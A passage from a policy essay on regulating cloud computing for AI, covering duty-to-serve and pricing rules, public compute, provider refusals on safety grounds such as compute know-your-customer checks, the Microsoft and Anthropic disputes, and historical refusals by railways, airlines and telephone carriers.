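Section 102's general rule would probably allow the price difference, because it applies only between similar customers, but the section's specific ban on volume and committed-spend discounts would forbid it. The provider might try to avoid the ban by publishing a price of $1.50 per chip for any customer who reserves for three years, regardless of how many chips they reserve. This would reward a long commitment rather than a large order, but a promise to pay for three years still looks like committed spending.

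Railway regulators faced the same problem. The Interstate Commerce Commission let railways charge less per ton for a full carload than for a smaller shipment, but for decades it resisted lower rates for full trainloads, which only the largest shippers could use. A cloud regulator could allow a discount for renting a whole rack of chips but not for renting 100,000 chips. This would give small developers a better deal, but the laboratory would still have a reason to leave.

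On access, the two customers have more in common. Each wants chips that the provider rents to the public, and each accepts the terms, so the start-up's size alone is a poor reason to refuse it. If there are not enough chips for both, section 102 forbids the provider to favour an affiliated laboratory. Its general rule might also forbid giving an unaffiliated laboratory priority only because it spends more, but that again depends on whether the two customers are similar enough.

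The laboratory's contract might not fall under the bill. The draft uses the usual definition of cloud computing as on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. A cluster that the provider builds to order after months of negotiation barely fits that definition.

### The economic case against

Public prices can harm customers in a market with few sellers, although the proposals assume they protect them. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard found that prices rose by 15–20% within a year. Concrete makers had been giving secret discounts to win each other's customers. Once they could see each other's prices, they gained less by undercutting a rival because the rival would notice and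 respond.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google could respond to one another in the same way. Requiring uniform prices would weaken competition further, because a provider that cut its price to win one customer would have to cut it for every similar customer. The risk is greatest for negotiated clusters, where providers now compete through private offers, and smaller for on-demand virtual machines, whose list prices are already public.

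Railway history also gives opponents a good argument. Nie and colleagues treat the end of secret railway rates as a success that cloud regulation should copy, but Congress later passed the Staggers Act of 1980, which let railways and shippers agree confidential rates by private contract and freed this traffic from the ordinary carrier duties. Average rates, adjusted for inflation, then fell for about two decades. Deregulation also changed much else, so private contracts explain only part of the fall. By then railways also had to compete with lorries, whereas a developer that needs a large cluster has few alternatives to a data centre.

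Long contracts also help pay for new capacity. CoreWeave has borrowed billions of dollars against its chips and its customers' contracts. Ramzanali's bill would allow such contracts but ban the discount that often persuades customers to sign them. Customers may still sign during a shortage to secure chips, but they would have less reason to when chips are plentiful, and lenders might then become more cautious. Separation would also end arrangements in which a provider funds a developer and gains influence over it, such as Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic.

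Other opponents doubt that the market needs such strong rules. An essay in Discourse Magazine, which the free-market Mercatus Center publishes, says that customers interviewed for a study by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, were not very worried about data-transfer fees or lock-in, and few asked for government action. Ofcom nevertheless referred the market for a full inquiry, which found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. Existing customers are also the wrong people to ask about a duty to serve, because providers have already accepted them. The growth of newer suppliers is a better argument against such rules, though the three leading companies still hold most of the market.

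Analysys Mason (2024), in a report for AWS, points out that European telecommunications rules grew out of efforts to open up state-controlled monopolies. The cloud has no such history. This is a fair reason not to copy those rules wholesale, but Congress began to regulate American railways in 1887 even though private companies had built and ran them. In a study for the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group that includes Google, the Brussels research centre ECIPE (2025) concludes that EU regulation has both helped and harmed customers' ability to choose and combine cloud services.

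The variety of cloud products would also make enforcement difficult. Ramzanali counts 356 products at AWS and more than 300 at Azure. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that equal-treatment rules may be only a second-best option if Congress adopts them without separation.

Most of these objections concern uniform prices, discounts and break-ups. They are much weaker against a modest rule requiring a provider to sell its standard virtual machines to anyone who pays the list price. However, that rule would not help a developer that needed a large cluster.

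### Publicly owned compute

A government could instead build data centres and rent them out. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a "public option" and expect it to put pressure on private providers' prices and quality. They also suggest a research cloud owned jointly by universities, non-profit organisations and the government, but warn that public money could strengthen the largest providers. The plan for a National AI Research Resource, a US programme to give researchers access to computing, would let the programme include commercial cloud services.

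The Open Markets Institute sees public compute as a supplement, for sensitive public data and for researchers, non-profits and start-ups that the market serves badly. Several governments are already trying versions of this. Vanderbilt University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists a study of public AI programmes in nine countries, and a 2025 California law set up a group to design a public cloud called CalCompute.

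These projects suit small customers better than large ones. Isambard-AI, Britain's national AI supercomputer, has 5,448 chips. It could easily provide 64 to a start-up, but the whole machine is about one eighteenth the size of the laboratory's cluster in the example above.

Public owners also turn people away, usually by limiting access to certain groups and choosing among applications. In the United States, a government-owned cloud would have to respect the First Amendment, which does not bind Amazon. A government that opened its cloud to websites in general could not exclude one because officials disliked its politics, but it could still refuse a dangerous training run under a neutral safety rule.

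Section 201 of Ramzanali's bill would also designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure. He says this would allow US officials to use the Defense Production Act to allocate cloud capacity for defence. That 1950 law lets the government put its own orders first, so other customers would then have to wait, even if the provider treated them all equally.

### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, limits what the state and local governments may do. If they restrict people's ability to own or use computers for lawful purposes, the restriction must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The law doesn't give anyone a right to buy computing power, so a provider such as Amazon can refuse customers in Montana as before.

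If Montana officials ordered cloud providers to refuse certain AI developers, the developers could use the Act to demand a compelling reason. A provider might also use the Act to challenge a local rule that forced it to accept customers, by arguing that the rule restricted the use of its own machines. But the Act is an ordinary statute, so Montana's legislature could override it with a later one, and the Act could not block a federal duty to serve.

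## The case for leaving providers free to refuse on safety grounds

Most proposals for a duty to serve contain little about customers whose projects are lawful but dangerous. Some AI governance researchers focus on those customers. They want cloud providers to learn more about the largest projects on their machines and, in some cases, to stop those projects.

Heim, Fist and colleagues make the most detailed case for leaving providers free to refuse customers on safety grounds in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They compare cloud providers with banks, which must check who their customers are and help to stop illegal payments. Their proposal would supplement the regulation of AI developers. It covers only frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so it would affect a few large customers.

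### Four roles for a cloud provider

As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models and data from theft. Heim and colleagues think good providers already keep out most opportunistic attackers but probably couldn't stop state-backed hackers. They suggest stricter security standards for data centres that can train frontier models.

The provider keeps records of who its customers are and how much computing power each one uses. It already does much of this for billing. Regulators could use the records to follow trends in AI development or to trace the developer responsible for an accident.

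A provider acting as a verifier checks what customers say about their work. A developer might claim, for example, that it used its chips to train several small models when it had actually trained one large model that the law required it to report. The provider would compare the claim with its own measurements and tell the regulator if they didn't match.

A provider acting as an enforcer limits or ends a customer's service. It could withhold chips until a developer showed that it had notified the government of a large training run, or refuse to run a model that lacked a required licence. It could also stop a run that used more computing power than the developer had approval for. Milder steps include slowing a customer's work, stopping a single job or fining the customer.

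Heim and colleagues would also let providers enforce their own terms of service and would encourage them to add terms on safe AI development. Amazon's general list of forbidden uses doesn't include training dangerous models, so terms like these would provide a clearer contractual basis for refusing service on safety grounds.

### What a provider can observe

A provider knows much more about the size of a customer's project than about its purpose. This is how Heim and colleagues describe the information available:

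| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Usually, for maintenance | Whether the chips are probably training a model or running a finished one |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers collect it | A closer estimate of the computation done |
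| The customer's code and data | Normally no, by design | What the model is learning and what it is for |

To estimate the size of a training run, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed the customer uses, and the running time. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single multiplications or additions). Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days.

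Large training runs also follow a pattern in which tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular ways and have little contact with the internet. In one set of experiments, software used measurements of this kind of activity to sort AI jobs by model type with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so the software might be less accurate with real customers, especially those who try to hide what they are doing.

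Even 95% accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider uses software to check 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs that customers should have reported. If the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it will find 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980. Nearly three quarters of the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. Heim and colleagues suggest following up doubtful cases before acting on them.

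A provider can't tell from these measurements whether a model designs medicines or toxins. Some newer chips can confirm a particular fact about a job, such as which safety test the customer ran, without exposing anything else. Heim and colleagues consider this promising but not yet proven in commercial use. Until it is, a provider that objects to a project's purpose will usually have to rely on what the customer, the press or the authorities tell it.

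### Know-your-customer checks

A provider can also ask customers for information about themselves. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that providers collect a company's registration documents, the names of its directors and the identities of the people who ultimately own or control it. The customer would also have to explain in general terms why it needs the computing power.

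The checks would apply above a set amount of computation, initially about what OpenAI needed to train GPT-4. The provider would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. A company might match if it were under US export restrictions, had unclear sources of money, or wanted far more computing power than the leading models require. The government could then order the provider to refuse that company.

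Egan and Heim draw warnings from banking. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller sums. Many banks also neglected their reporting duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. An AI developer could similarly divide its work among providers, and a provider that faced no penalty might not check carefully.

The checks would also miss dangerous projects that need little computing power. A start-up that trained a model of virus mutations on 64 chips for a week would use 10,752 chip-hours. The 60,000-chip run in Heim and colleagues' estimate would use about 130 million, roughly 12,000 times as many. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some small models raise concerns about biochemical weapons, but would leave them to other safeguards.

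In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require infrastructure providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and to report foreign customers' largest training runs. The rule would not cover American customers. According to Heim and colleagues, the government could use it to restrict accounts only over malicious cyber activity, not to stop a foreign developer from training a model that might be dangerous later.

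In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which was one of the legal grounds for the rule. The identity checks also rested on an order that Trump had signed in 2021, but the rule was still only a proposal when Ramzanali drafted his bill in 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also describes KYC checks for large-scale computing as a proposal. Its version is stricter than Egan and Heim's, because providers would have to refuse large amounts of computing power to any customer who had not been verified and approved.

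### Permission, obligation and trust

People who defend a provider's power to refuse may be making any of three claims:

- The law should allow providers to refuse customers on safety grounds.
- The law should require them to refuse when the state orders it.
- Governments should trust them to decide alone, without outside review.

Heim and colleagues mainly defend requiring providers to carry out state orders, though they accept that providers may also refuse customers under their own terms of service. They want providers to be supervised, and suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for providers. They also want formal rules on who may use computing power on a large scale, and a process for appeals. Egan and Heim similarly would have the government decide which customers are too risky.

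A law could require cloud providers to serve every customer except those the state tells them to refuse, which would leave them no discretion. Giving them discretion requires a further argument, which has three premises. A few companies control large-scale computing and can withhold it. These companies can act faster than legislators. Some dangerous projects are lawful, so perhaps nobody will stop them if the provider doesn't.

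### Can one provider stop a dangerous project?

Egan and Heim note that a provider can withhold computing power at any time by switching off a rented chip, whereas a company can't call back a chip it has exported.

Concentration among cloud providers supports the argument less than it seems to. A developer that Amazon turns away can try Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave or SpaceX, and needs only one of them to accept. Providers that agreed to refuse the same customer would face a greater antitrust risk than one refusing alone. A government order can bind all of them at once, so concentration is a better reason to require providers to refuse than to let them choose.

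Heim and colleagues' solution to developers splitting their work among providers also depends on every provider applying the same reporting threshold. They suggest setting it just above the size of today's largest training runs. The next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation, so a developer trying to stay below the threshold would have to divide its work among more than ten providers. Few could do this without anyone noticing.

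Some developers, such as Google, train their models in their own data centres, so leaving providers free to refuse is unlikely to restrain them. Heim and colleagues think regulators may have to inspect such companies directly.

A single refusal may still be useful, because a developer can lose months looking for another large cluster during a chip shortage, which gives the authorities time to investigate. A provider may also reasonably not want to take part in a project it believes is dangerous, even if another provider will. That is a good reason to permit refusal, though it doesn't prove that refusal makes the public much safer.

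### Speed, and Microsoft's refusal of an Israeli military unit

The Commerce Department's slow progress on its rule supports the claim that providers can act sooner than governments. Amazon took Parler offline about a day after giving notice. But providers can't act until they know about a problem, and Microsoft learned of a serious one from journalists.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Amnesty International (2025), the unit used Azure to collect, replay and analyse millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Khaleej Times, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit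 over mass surveillance of Palestinians*, 2025).

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. A provider can learn both facts from its billing records, but neither reveals what the stored files contain. Microsoft said the accounts had broken its terms of use. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* also quotes Smith stating a general principle: "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians."

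The refusal was narrow, since Microsoft kept the ministry as a customer and continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. According to the news agency JNS, the Guardian described it as the first known case of a US technology company ending services to the Israeli military since the Gaza war began.

Some critics thought Microsoft had done too little. A group of its own workers, No Azure for Apartheid, wanted the company to end all ties with the Israeli military. In a letter, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups called on Microsoft to suspend any business that was contributing to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

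Supporters of the Israeli military could object that Microsoft did too much. Acting on preliminary evidence and without a court ruling, a foreign company took a tool away from an army at war. If the surveillance was lawful in Israel, Microsoft put its own judgement above an elected government's. Both sets of critics can fairly ask why Microsoft should decide how much surveillance is acceptable. Even so, a duty to serve every lawful customer might have required Microsoft to keep helping with surveillance it considered wrong.

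A regulator with emergency powers could order a temporary suspension in days, so it is a better comparison for speed than a legislature. Private providers are clearly faster only where no regulator has such powers, as is currently the case for most frontier training in the United States.

### Commercial reasons to refuse or to look away

A provider may have money at stake when it decides whether a customer is dangerous. Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI and sells it computing power, so Microsoft would lose a great deal by refusing to serve it. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with such close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. Providers left to themselves may be stricter with small customers than with the large developers whose models are the most capable.

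The provider may also compete with the customer. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, which owns the rival Grok models. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). After the deal, he wrote that SpaceX had reserved the right to take back its computing power if Anthropic's AI acted in ways that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that the companies' press release didn't mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

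The wording would give SpaceX a lot of discretion. A court could decide fairly easily whether a customer had attacked other computers, but people disagree about whether training a more powerful model harms humanity. If the contract doesn't say who decides, SpaceX could act on its own view and leave Anthropic to sue. A written clause would at least warn the customer, and one that named specific tests or incidents would be harder to use as a pretext.

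SpaceX has little need for a safety clause to take back the chips it rents to Anthropic. The agreement runs to May 2029 and is worth nearly $45 billion, but either side may end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk later said the firm commitment lasts only 180 days, after which the 90-day notice applies. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that the short term lets SpaceX recover the chips if it needs them for Grok.

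Parameter quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term and might need the computing power back if supplies became "super tight", though it would give Anthropic a reasonable way out. If SpaceX did end the contract, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was worried about humanity, short of chips, trying to slow a competitor, or all three. Freedom to end a contract makes it easy for a provider to refuse service over honest safety concerns, but it also makes dishonest safety claims hard to detect.

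### Mistakes and official pressure

A mistaken refusal can be expensive. Suppose a provider charges $2 per chip-hour and wrongly suspends a training run on 60,000 chips for a week. The developer loses about $20 million worth of computing time, and its competitors gain a week on it. Under standard terms like Amazon's, the developer may also gain little by suing.

Mistakenly accepting a customer could do far more harm than mistakenly refusing one, and the harm could fall on people with no connection to the contract. A provider can reverse a refusal by restoring the account, but nobody could undo an epidemic that a model had helped someone start. This is the best reason to let a provider act before it is certain. But it justifies a pause better than a permanent ban, because a pause also guards against the danger while someone checks the evidence. Providers could further reduce the harm from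 a mistaken pause by saving the developer's work before shutting off its chips.

Egan and Heim propose that providers keep records of the customers they accept and refuse above the threshold. These records would help an investigator see whether a provider had treated similar projects differently. Heim and colleagues go further and ask for an appeal, but only as part of a system of licences and official rules. They do not say how a customer would challenge a refusal based only on the provider's own terms of service.

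Officials can also get around limits on their own power by pressing providers to drop a customer, as they may have done when Amazon dropped WikiLeaks. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held that a state regulator could not coerce insurers into dropping the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, to punish its advocacy. A customer can rely on that rule only if it finds out about the pressure and can prove it. A formal order would be easier to challenge because it names the official responsible and its legal basis.

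### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

The state can also press a supplier to serve, as the US Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic. The service was access to AI models rather than rented chips, but the two sides disagreed over whether some lawful uses are too dangerous to supply.

The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in its court petition that it dropped every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

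Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes the department's answer that private vendors should not dictate how it used a technology once it had acquired it. This is a serious objection to private discretion, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's managers. Anthropic could reply that it was only declining to help, not stopping the government from doing anything, and that the department could buy from someone else.

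On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Military contractors were to cut their commercial ties with it. Hegseth had also proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology.

The department relied on two statutes, and two courts reached different results. In August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco struck down and permanently blocked the designation under one statute. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She also wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Her ruling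 protects a company that argues publicly for limits on its products, but it doesn't require the government to accept those limits.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department may therefore bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it, though the rest of the federal government may still buy them.

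Under the majority's reasoning, a company may refuse a lawful use but can lose a whole area of business for it. A cloud provider could face the same treatment. If Microsoft applied its rule against mass surveillance to the US military, officials might argue that a supplier able to switch off a service is a supply chain risk. A large provider might be able to afford the loss, but a smaller one would have a strong reason to do whatever the government asked.

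Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that its full bench would probably rehear the case. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full bench had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

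## How railways, airlines and telephone companies refuse dangerous or unlawful traffic

Companies with a duty to serve have always been able to turn some people away. Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* (2023) traces how American innkeepers, carriers, utilities and banks have done so since the nineteenth century. He uses "deplatforming" for any exclusion of a person, business or activity from an important service, not just for bans from social media. He concludes that American law has never recognised an absolute duty to serve or an absolute right to exclude. Companies could refuse customers for good reasons, and courts or regulators decided which reasons qualified.

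Companies could protect the service itself by refusing customers who had not paid their bills or who disrupted it for others, and by turning people away when there was no space. They could also refuse people who might injure other users or the wider public, and they could refuse service to help enforce laws against gambling or obscenity.

Courts sometimes let a company refuse a customer before any harm had happened. In an 1835 case about a steamboat that had refused a coach operator who wanted to solicit its passengers, Justice Joseph Story remarked that the boat could equally refuse a known thief before he had stolen anything. But a company could not refuse people merely because it disliked them. In an 1880 case, a railway claimed that a Black woman it had ejected from the ladies' car was a notorious courtesan. The judge told the jury that a carrier must take "good, bad, and indifferent"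 passengers if they behave properly on the journey.

Sitaraman draws a sharp distinction between banning an act and banning a person. In 1897 a federal court accepted that the Post Office could refuse to carry illegal lottery mail, but held that it could not cut off an alleged lottery promoter from all mail without due process. A mistaken ban does more damage when it applies to a person, so Sitaraman wants sound evidence for such bans and a way back for people wrongly excluded. Banks often provide neither, and by some accounts one bad entry in a screening agency's files can keep a person from opening an account for five years.

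He also wants companies to publish their rules, warn customers and let them appeal. Public authorities should set at least some of the rules, because a private company may profit from harmful traffic or refuse service to help its own business. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated pipelines as well as railways, examined a pipeline company's refusal to carry small batches of oil. The company said they would contaminate larger batches. The ICC rejected this excuse and pointed out that the interests behind the company also controlled the biggest shipper.

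This history shows that a duty to serve can have exceptions, but "reasonable" is a weak guide to what they should be. Northern courts before the Civil War thought that carriers had to accept passengers of every race but could segregate them, and Southern states later required segregation. Sitaraman acknowledges that rules on exclusion will reflect the prejudices of their time. Much therefore depends on who applies the standard, which by law differs between industries.

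| Traffic | Who decides | What the decision rests on | Who bears most of the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous rail cargo | Safety agencies, through general rules | Technical evidence gathered in advance | The railway and people near the line |
| Airline passengers | The airline, often the captain | What the crew knows at the time | The passenger left behind |
| Gambling lines | A law enforcement agency | Its own written notice | The subscriber |
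| Suspected illegal calls | The telephone company, usually with software | Calling patterns and caller ID data | Lawful callers and the people they wanted to reach |

### Nuclear waste and chlorine on the railways

A railway must generally carry dangerous goods that meet federal safety rules, even if it thinks the rules are too weak. The leading decision is the Sixth Circuit's *Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1979). In 1976 a federal energy agency and several electricity companies complained that railways in the eastern United States would not publish rates for spent reactor fuel and low-level nuclear waste. The railways did carry this material, but under private contracts that let them stop at will and limited their liability. The contracts also required special trains of fewer than five cars, moving slowly over chosen routes. The Commission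 ordered the railways to publish rates, and twenty-two of them challenged the order in court.

The railways argued that they had never held themselves out to the public as carriers of nuclear material. The court replied that Congress had made railways common carriers by statute, so they could not escape their duties by calling themselves private carriers for one kind of cargo.

They also argued that the cargo was uniquely dangerous, and described their own safety records as "lamentably poor". The court held that a railway could not refuse a shipment as too dangerous if it met the standards of the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A railway that thought the standards inadequate should raise this with those agencies, and the judges noted that none of the twenty-two had ever commented on the agencies' rules. Each could still ask the ICC to approve stricter precautions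 on its own lines, such as special trains, but would have to prove that they were reasonable. Relevant evidence would include the condition of its track and the number of people living nearby.

The rule rests partly on the expertise of the Department of Transportation, which Congress had made responsible for the safe carriage of radioactive material in 1966, taking over from the ICC. It also reflects the risk of sending refused cargo by road. The ICC had found that lorries would carry smaller loads than trains and need to make many more trips, which would raise the chance of an accident and expose more people to radiation. A railway that considered only its own risk would overlook this danger.

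Thirty years later Union Pacific tried to refuse chlorine, a gas that can kill when inhaled. US Magnesium, which produces chlorine as a by-product in Utah, had asked for rates to four customers in Louisiana and Texas. The Surface Transportation Board (2009), which had replaced the ICC, said the journeys would average 1,900 miles and pass through two places that the government classed as High Threat Urban Areas. Union Pacific said the customers could buy chlorine from suppliers within a few hundred miles. In a filing quoted in a news report posted by the train drivers' union BLET, it added that it would have encouraged such long shipments if it had cared mainly about profit.

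Watson reported in *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat* that the Department of Transportation and the Transportation Security Administration both sided with the shippers, and that CSX was the only other railway to support Union Pacific.

The Board ruled against Union Pacific in June 2009. Chemical Facility Security News' *STB Decision on UP Petition* (2009) reports that the Board put the burden of proof on the carrier. Union Pacific had not shown that enough chlorine was available nearby or that the journeys were unsafe, and it had carried US Magnesium's chlorine to two of the four destinations within the previous two years. The Transportation Security Administration had said that existing precautions adequately addressed the risk, and the Board would not substitute its own judgement. The Board limited its ruling to the facts of the case.

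Union Pacific's argument still had some merit. Federal rules cover how tank cars are built and trains are routed, but generally not whether a particular journey is worth making. If chlorine is available 200 miles away, hauling it 1,900 miles exposes more people to danger for little benefit. Under the railway model, a carrier that notices this must carry the cargo until it persuades a regulator that it shouldn't have to.

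A carrier that can't refuse dangerous cargo may also have to pay when something goes wrong. In 2005 a train collision at Graniteville, South Carolina, released chlorine that killed nine people. Railways wanted shippers to share such risks, but the 2009 decision left the question open because Union Pacific had not raised it. Union Pacific later wrote terms that would have made shippers cover all liabilities except those caused by its own negligence or fault. The Surface Transportation Board declined to approve them in 2013 because it found the wording too broad and the justification inadequate.

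A railway can try to recover its costs by charging more for dangerous cargo, but the Surface Transportation Board supervises those prices too. The Board (2010) found Union Pacific's rates for moving US Magnesium's chlorine to two places in Arizona unreasonably high and ordered relief worth up to $1 million over five years. A federal court upheld that decision (FindLaw, *Union Pac. R.R. Co. v. Surface Transp. Bd., No. 10-1019*, 2010).

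The duty was disputed again in 2015. Congress had ordered railways to install an automatic braking system by the end of that year on main lines that carried such chemicals. Many railways were behind schedule and warned that they would stop carrying the chemicals rather than break the law. In *American Chemistry Council, The Chlorine Institute, and the Fertilizer Institute* (Surface Transportation Board, 2015), three industry groups asked the Board to declare that the railways could not do so. Congress then postponed the deadline by three years, which removed the immediate conflict.

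### The captain's decision

Federal law gives airlines much more freedom. Under 49 U.S.C. 44902(b), an airline may refuse to carry a passenger or property that it decides "is, or might be, inimical to safety". The words "might be" mean that the airline does not have to show that the passenger was probably dangerous.

The main early case is Williams v. Trans World Airlines (1975). In 1969 Robert Williams, a Black civil rights leader, wanted to fly from London to Detroit. He had lived abroad for years to avoid a kidnapping charge in North Carolina, which the state later dropped. The FBI told Trans World Airlines (TWA) that he was a fugitive and might be armed and dangerous, and the airline refused to take him. Williams sued and lost. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that an airline's decision must be rational and not arbitrary given what it knew at the time.

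Cerqueira v. American Airlines (2008) shows how hard it is to win under this test. In December 2003 John Cerqueira, an American of Portuguese origin, boarded a flight from Boston to Florida. Crew members became suspicious of him and of two Israeli men in his row, whom he did not know. The captain had all three removed. Police questioned them and found no threat, but the airline still refused to put Cerqueira on another flight. A jury decided that it had discriminated against him and awarded $400,000.

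The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, threw out the verdict. It held that the passenger must prove the decision was arbitrary or capricious, and that a captain may rely on what the crew reports without investigating, even if the report is exaggerated or wrong. Nor would it attribute any bias on a flight attendant's part to a captain who did not know about it. These rules protect captains who have to decide within minutes. The refusal to rebook Cerqueira is harder to defend, because by then the police had checked him and the airline no longer had to decide quickly.

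The Ninth Circuit put the test slightly differently in Cordero v. Cia Mexicana de Aviacion (1982), asking whether the airline's opinion was reasonable given the information it had when it needed to decide. According to Sitaraman, this version also required no in-depth investigation.

A simple calculation explains why the law allows airlines to make so many mistakes. Suppose that wrongly removing a passenger does $2,000 of harm, including lost time, and that carrying an attacker does $1 billion. Removing a passenger then reduces the expected loss whenever the chance that the passenger is an attacker exceeds $2,000 divided by $1 billion, or one in 500,000. But if the airline removed people at exactly that level of risk, all but one of every 500,000 people removed would be innocent. Section 44902(b) does not require the airline to compensate them for the harm they suffer to make everyone else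 safer.

An airline that pays little when it wrongly refuses passengers has little incentive to avoid doing so. After the attacks of September 2001, the Department of Transportation accused several airlines of removing passengers because they were, or seemed to be, Arab, Muslim or South Asian. American Airlines denied breaking the law but agreed in 2004 to spend $1.5 million on civil rights training. A regulator can look for patterns across many flights, whereas a passenger who sues usually has evidence about only one.

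Airlines can also refuse a passenger for much longer than one flight. They keep their own lists of banned passengers, mostly people who endangered others or ignored the crew, and since the Covid-19 pandemic some have called for one list that would bind every carrier. A passenger banned by one airline can now usually fly with another, but a shared list would remove that choice. Sitaraman describes the weak remedies for people on the government's separate no-fly list, which covered about 64,000 people. They receive no advance notice, may not learn all the reasons, and can submit evidence but don't get a live hearing.

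### Gambling lines and police notices

Telephone and telegraph companies had to deal with illegal betting long before they had software to detect it. Bookmakers needed racing results quickly and got them over private wires. In 1940 a federal court in Ohio upheld Western Union's decision to disconnect a customer who sent racing information to bookmakers. The court said the company was obliged to stop a service that helped a business break the law.

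Telephone companies that did nothing might be prosecuted for helping bookmakers, but courts also said that they could not refuse service on mere suspicion or because of a customer's bad character. Congress settled the question for interstate gambling in the Wire Act of 1961. Under 18 U.S.C. 1084(d), a federal, state or local law enforcement agency may notify a carrier in writing that a customer is using or will use a line to send or receive illegal gambling information. The carrier must then give the customer reasonable notice and cut off the line.

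The carrier does not have to judge whether the agency is right. The law protects it from damages and penalties for anything it does to comply with the notice. The agency needs no court order before it sends the notice, but customers can ask a court or other competent tribunal to keep or restore their service. In 1963 a federal court in Chicago upheld the provision against a challenge from Telephone News System, which supplied racing news by telephone, and the Supreme Court affirmed the next year without a full opinion.

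Carriers know what to expect under this arrangement, and customers can challenge the agency named in the notice. But an agency that overreaches faces few consequences, and a carrier that is immune from liability has no financial reason to question the notice. A bookmaker who is breaking the law is unlikely to sue, and a lawful business may lose customers before a court hears its case.

In April 2009, Minnesota's Department of Public Safety tested the law's reach by sending notices that told eleven telephone and internet companies to block residents' access to about 200 gambling websites. Congress had written the provision for lines that a carrier supplied to a gambling business, but these websites mostly got their connections from companies other than the eleven. The FCC also did not class internet access as common carriage at the time. A trade group sued, arguing among other things that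 the state was also blocking lawful speech, and Minnesota withdrew the notices about six weeks after sending them.

### A threat from a prosecutor

Officials can get the same result without a formal notice, as in Carlin Communications v. Mountain States Telephone and Telegraph (1987). Carlin sold recorded sexual messages over numbers supplied by Mountain Bell, the telephone company in Arizona, and the two companies shared the fees callers paid. A county prosecutor threatened to charge Mountain Bell with distributing sexual material to minors. Mountain Bell cut Carlin off, then adopted a policy of excluding all adult entertainment from its recorded-message service.

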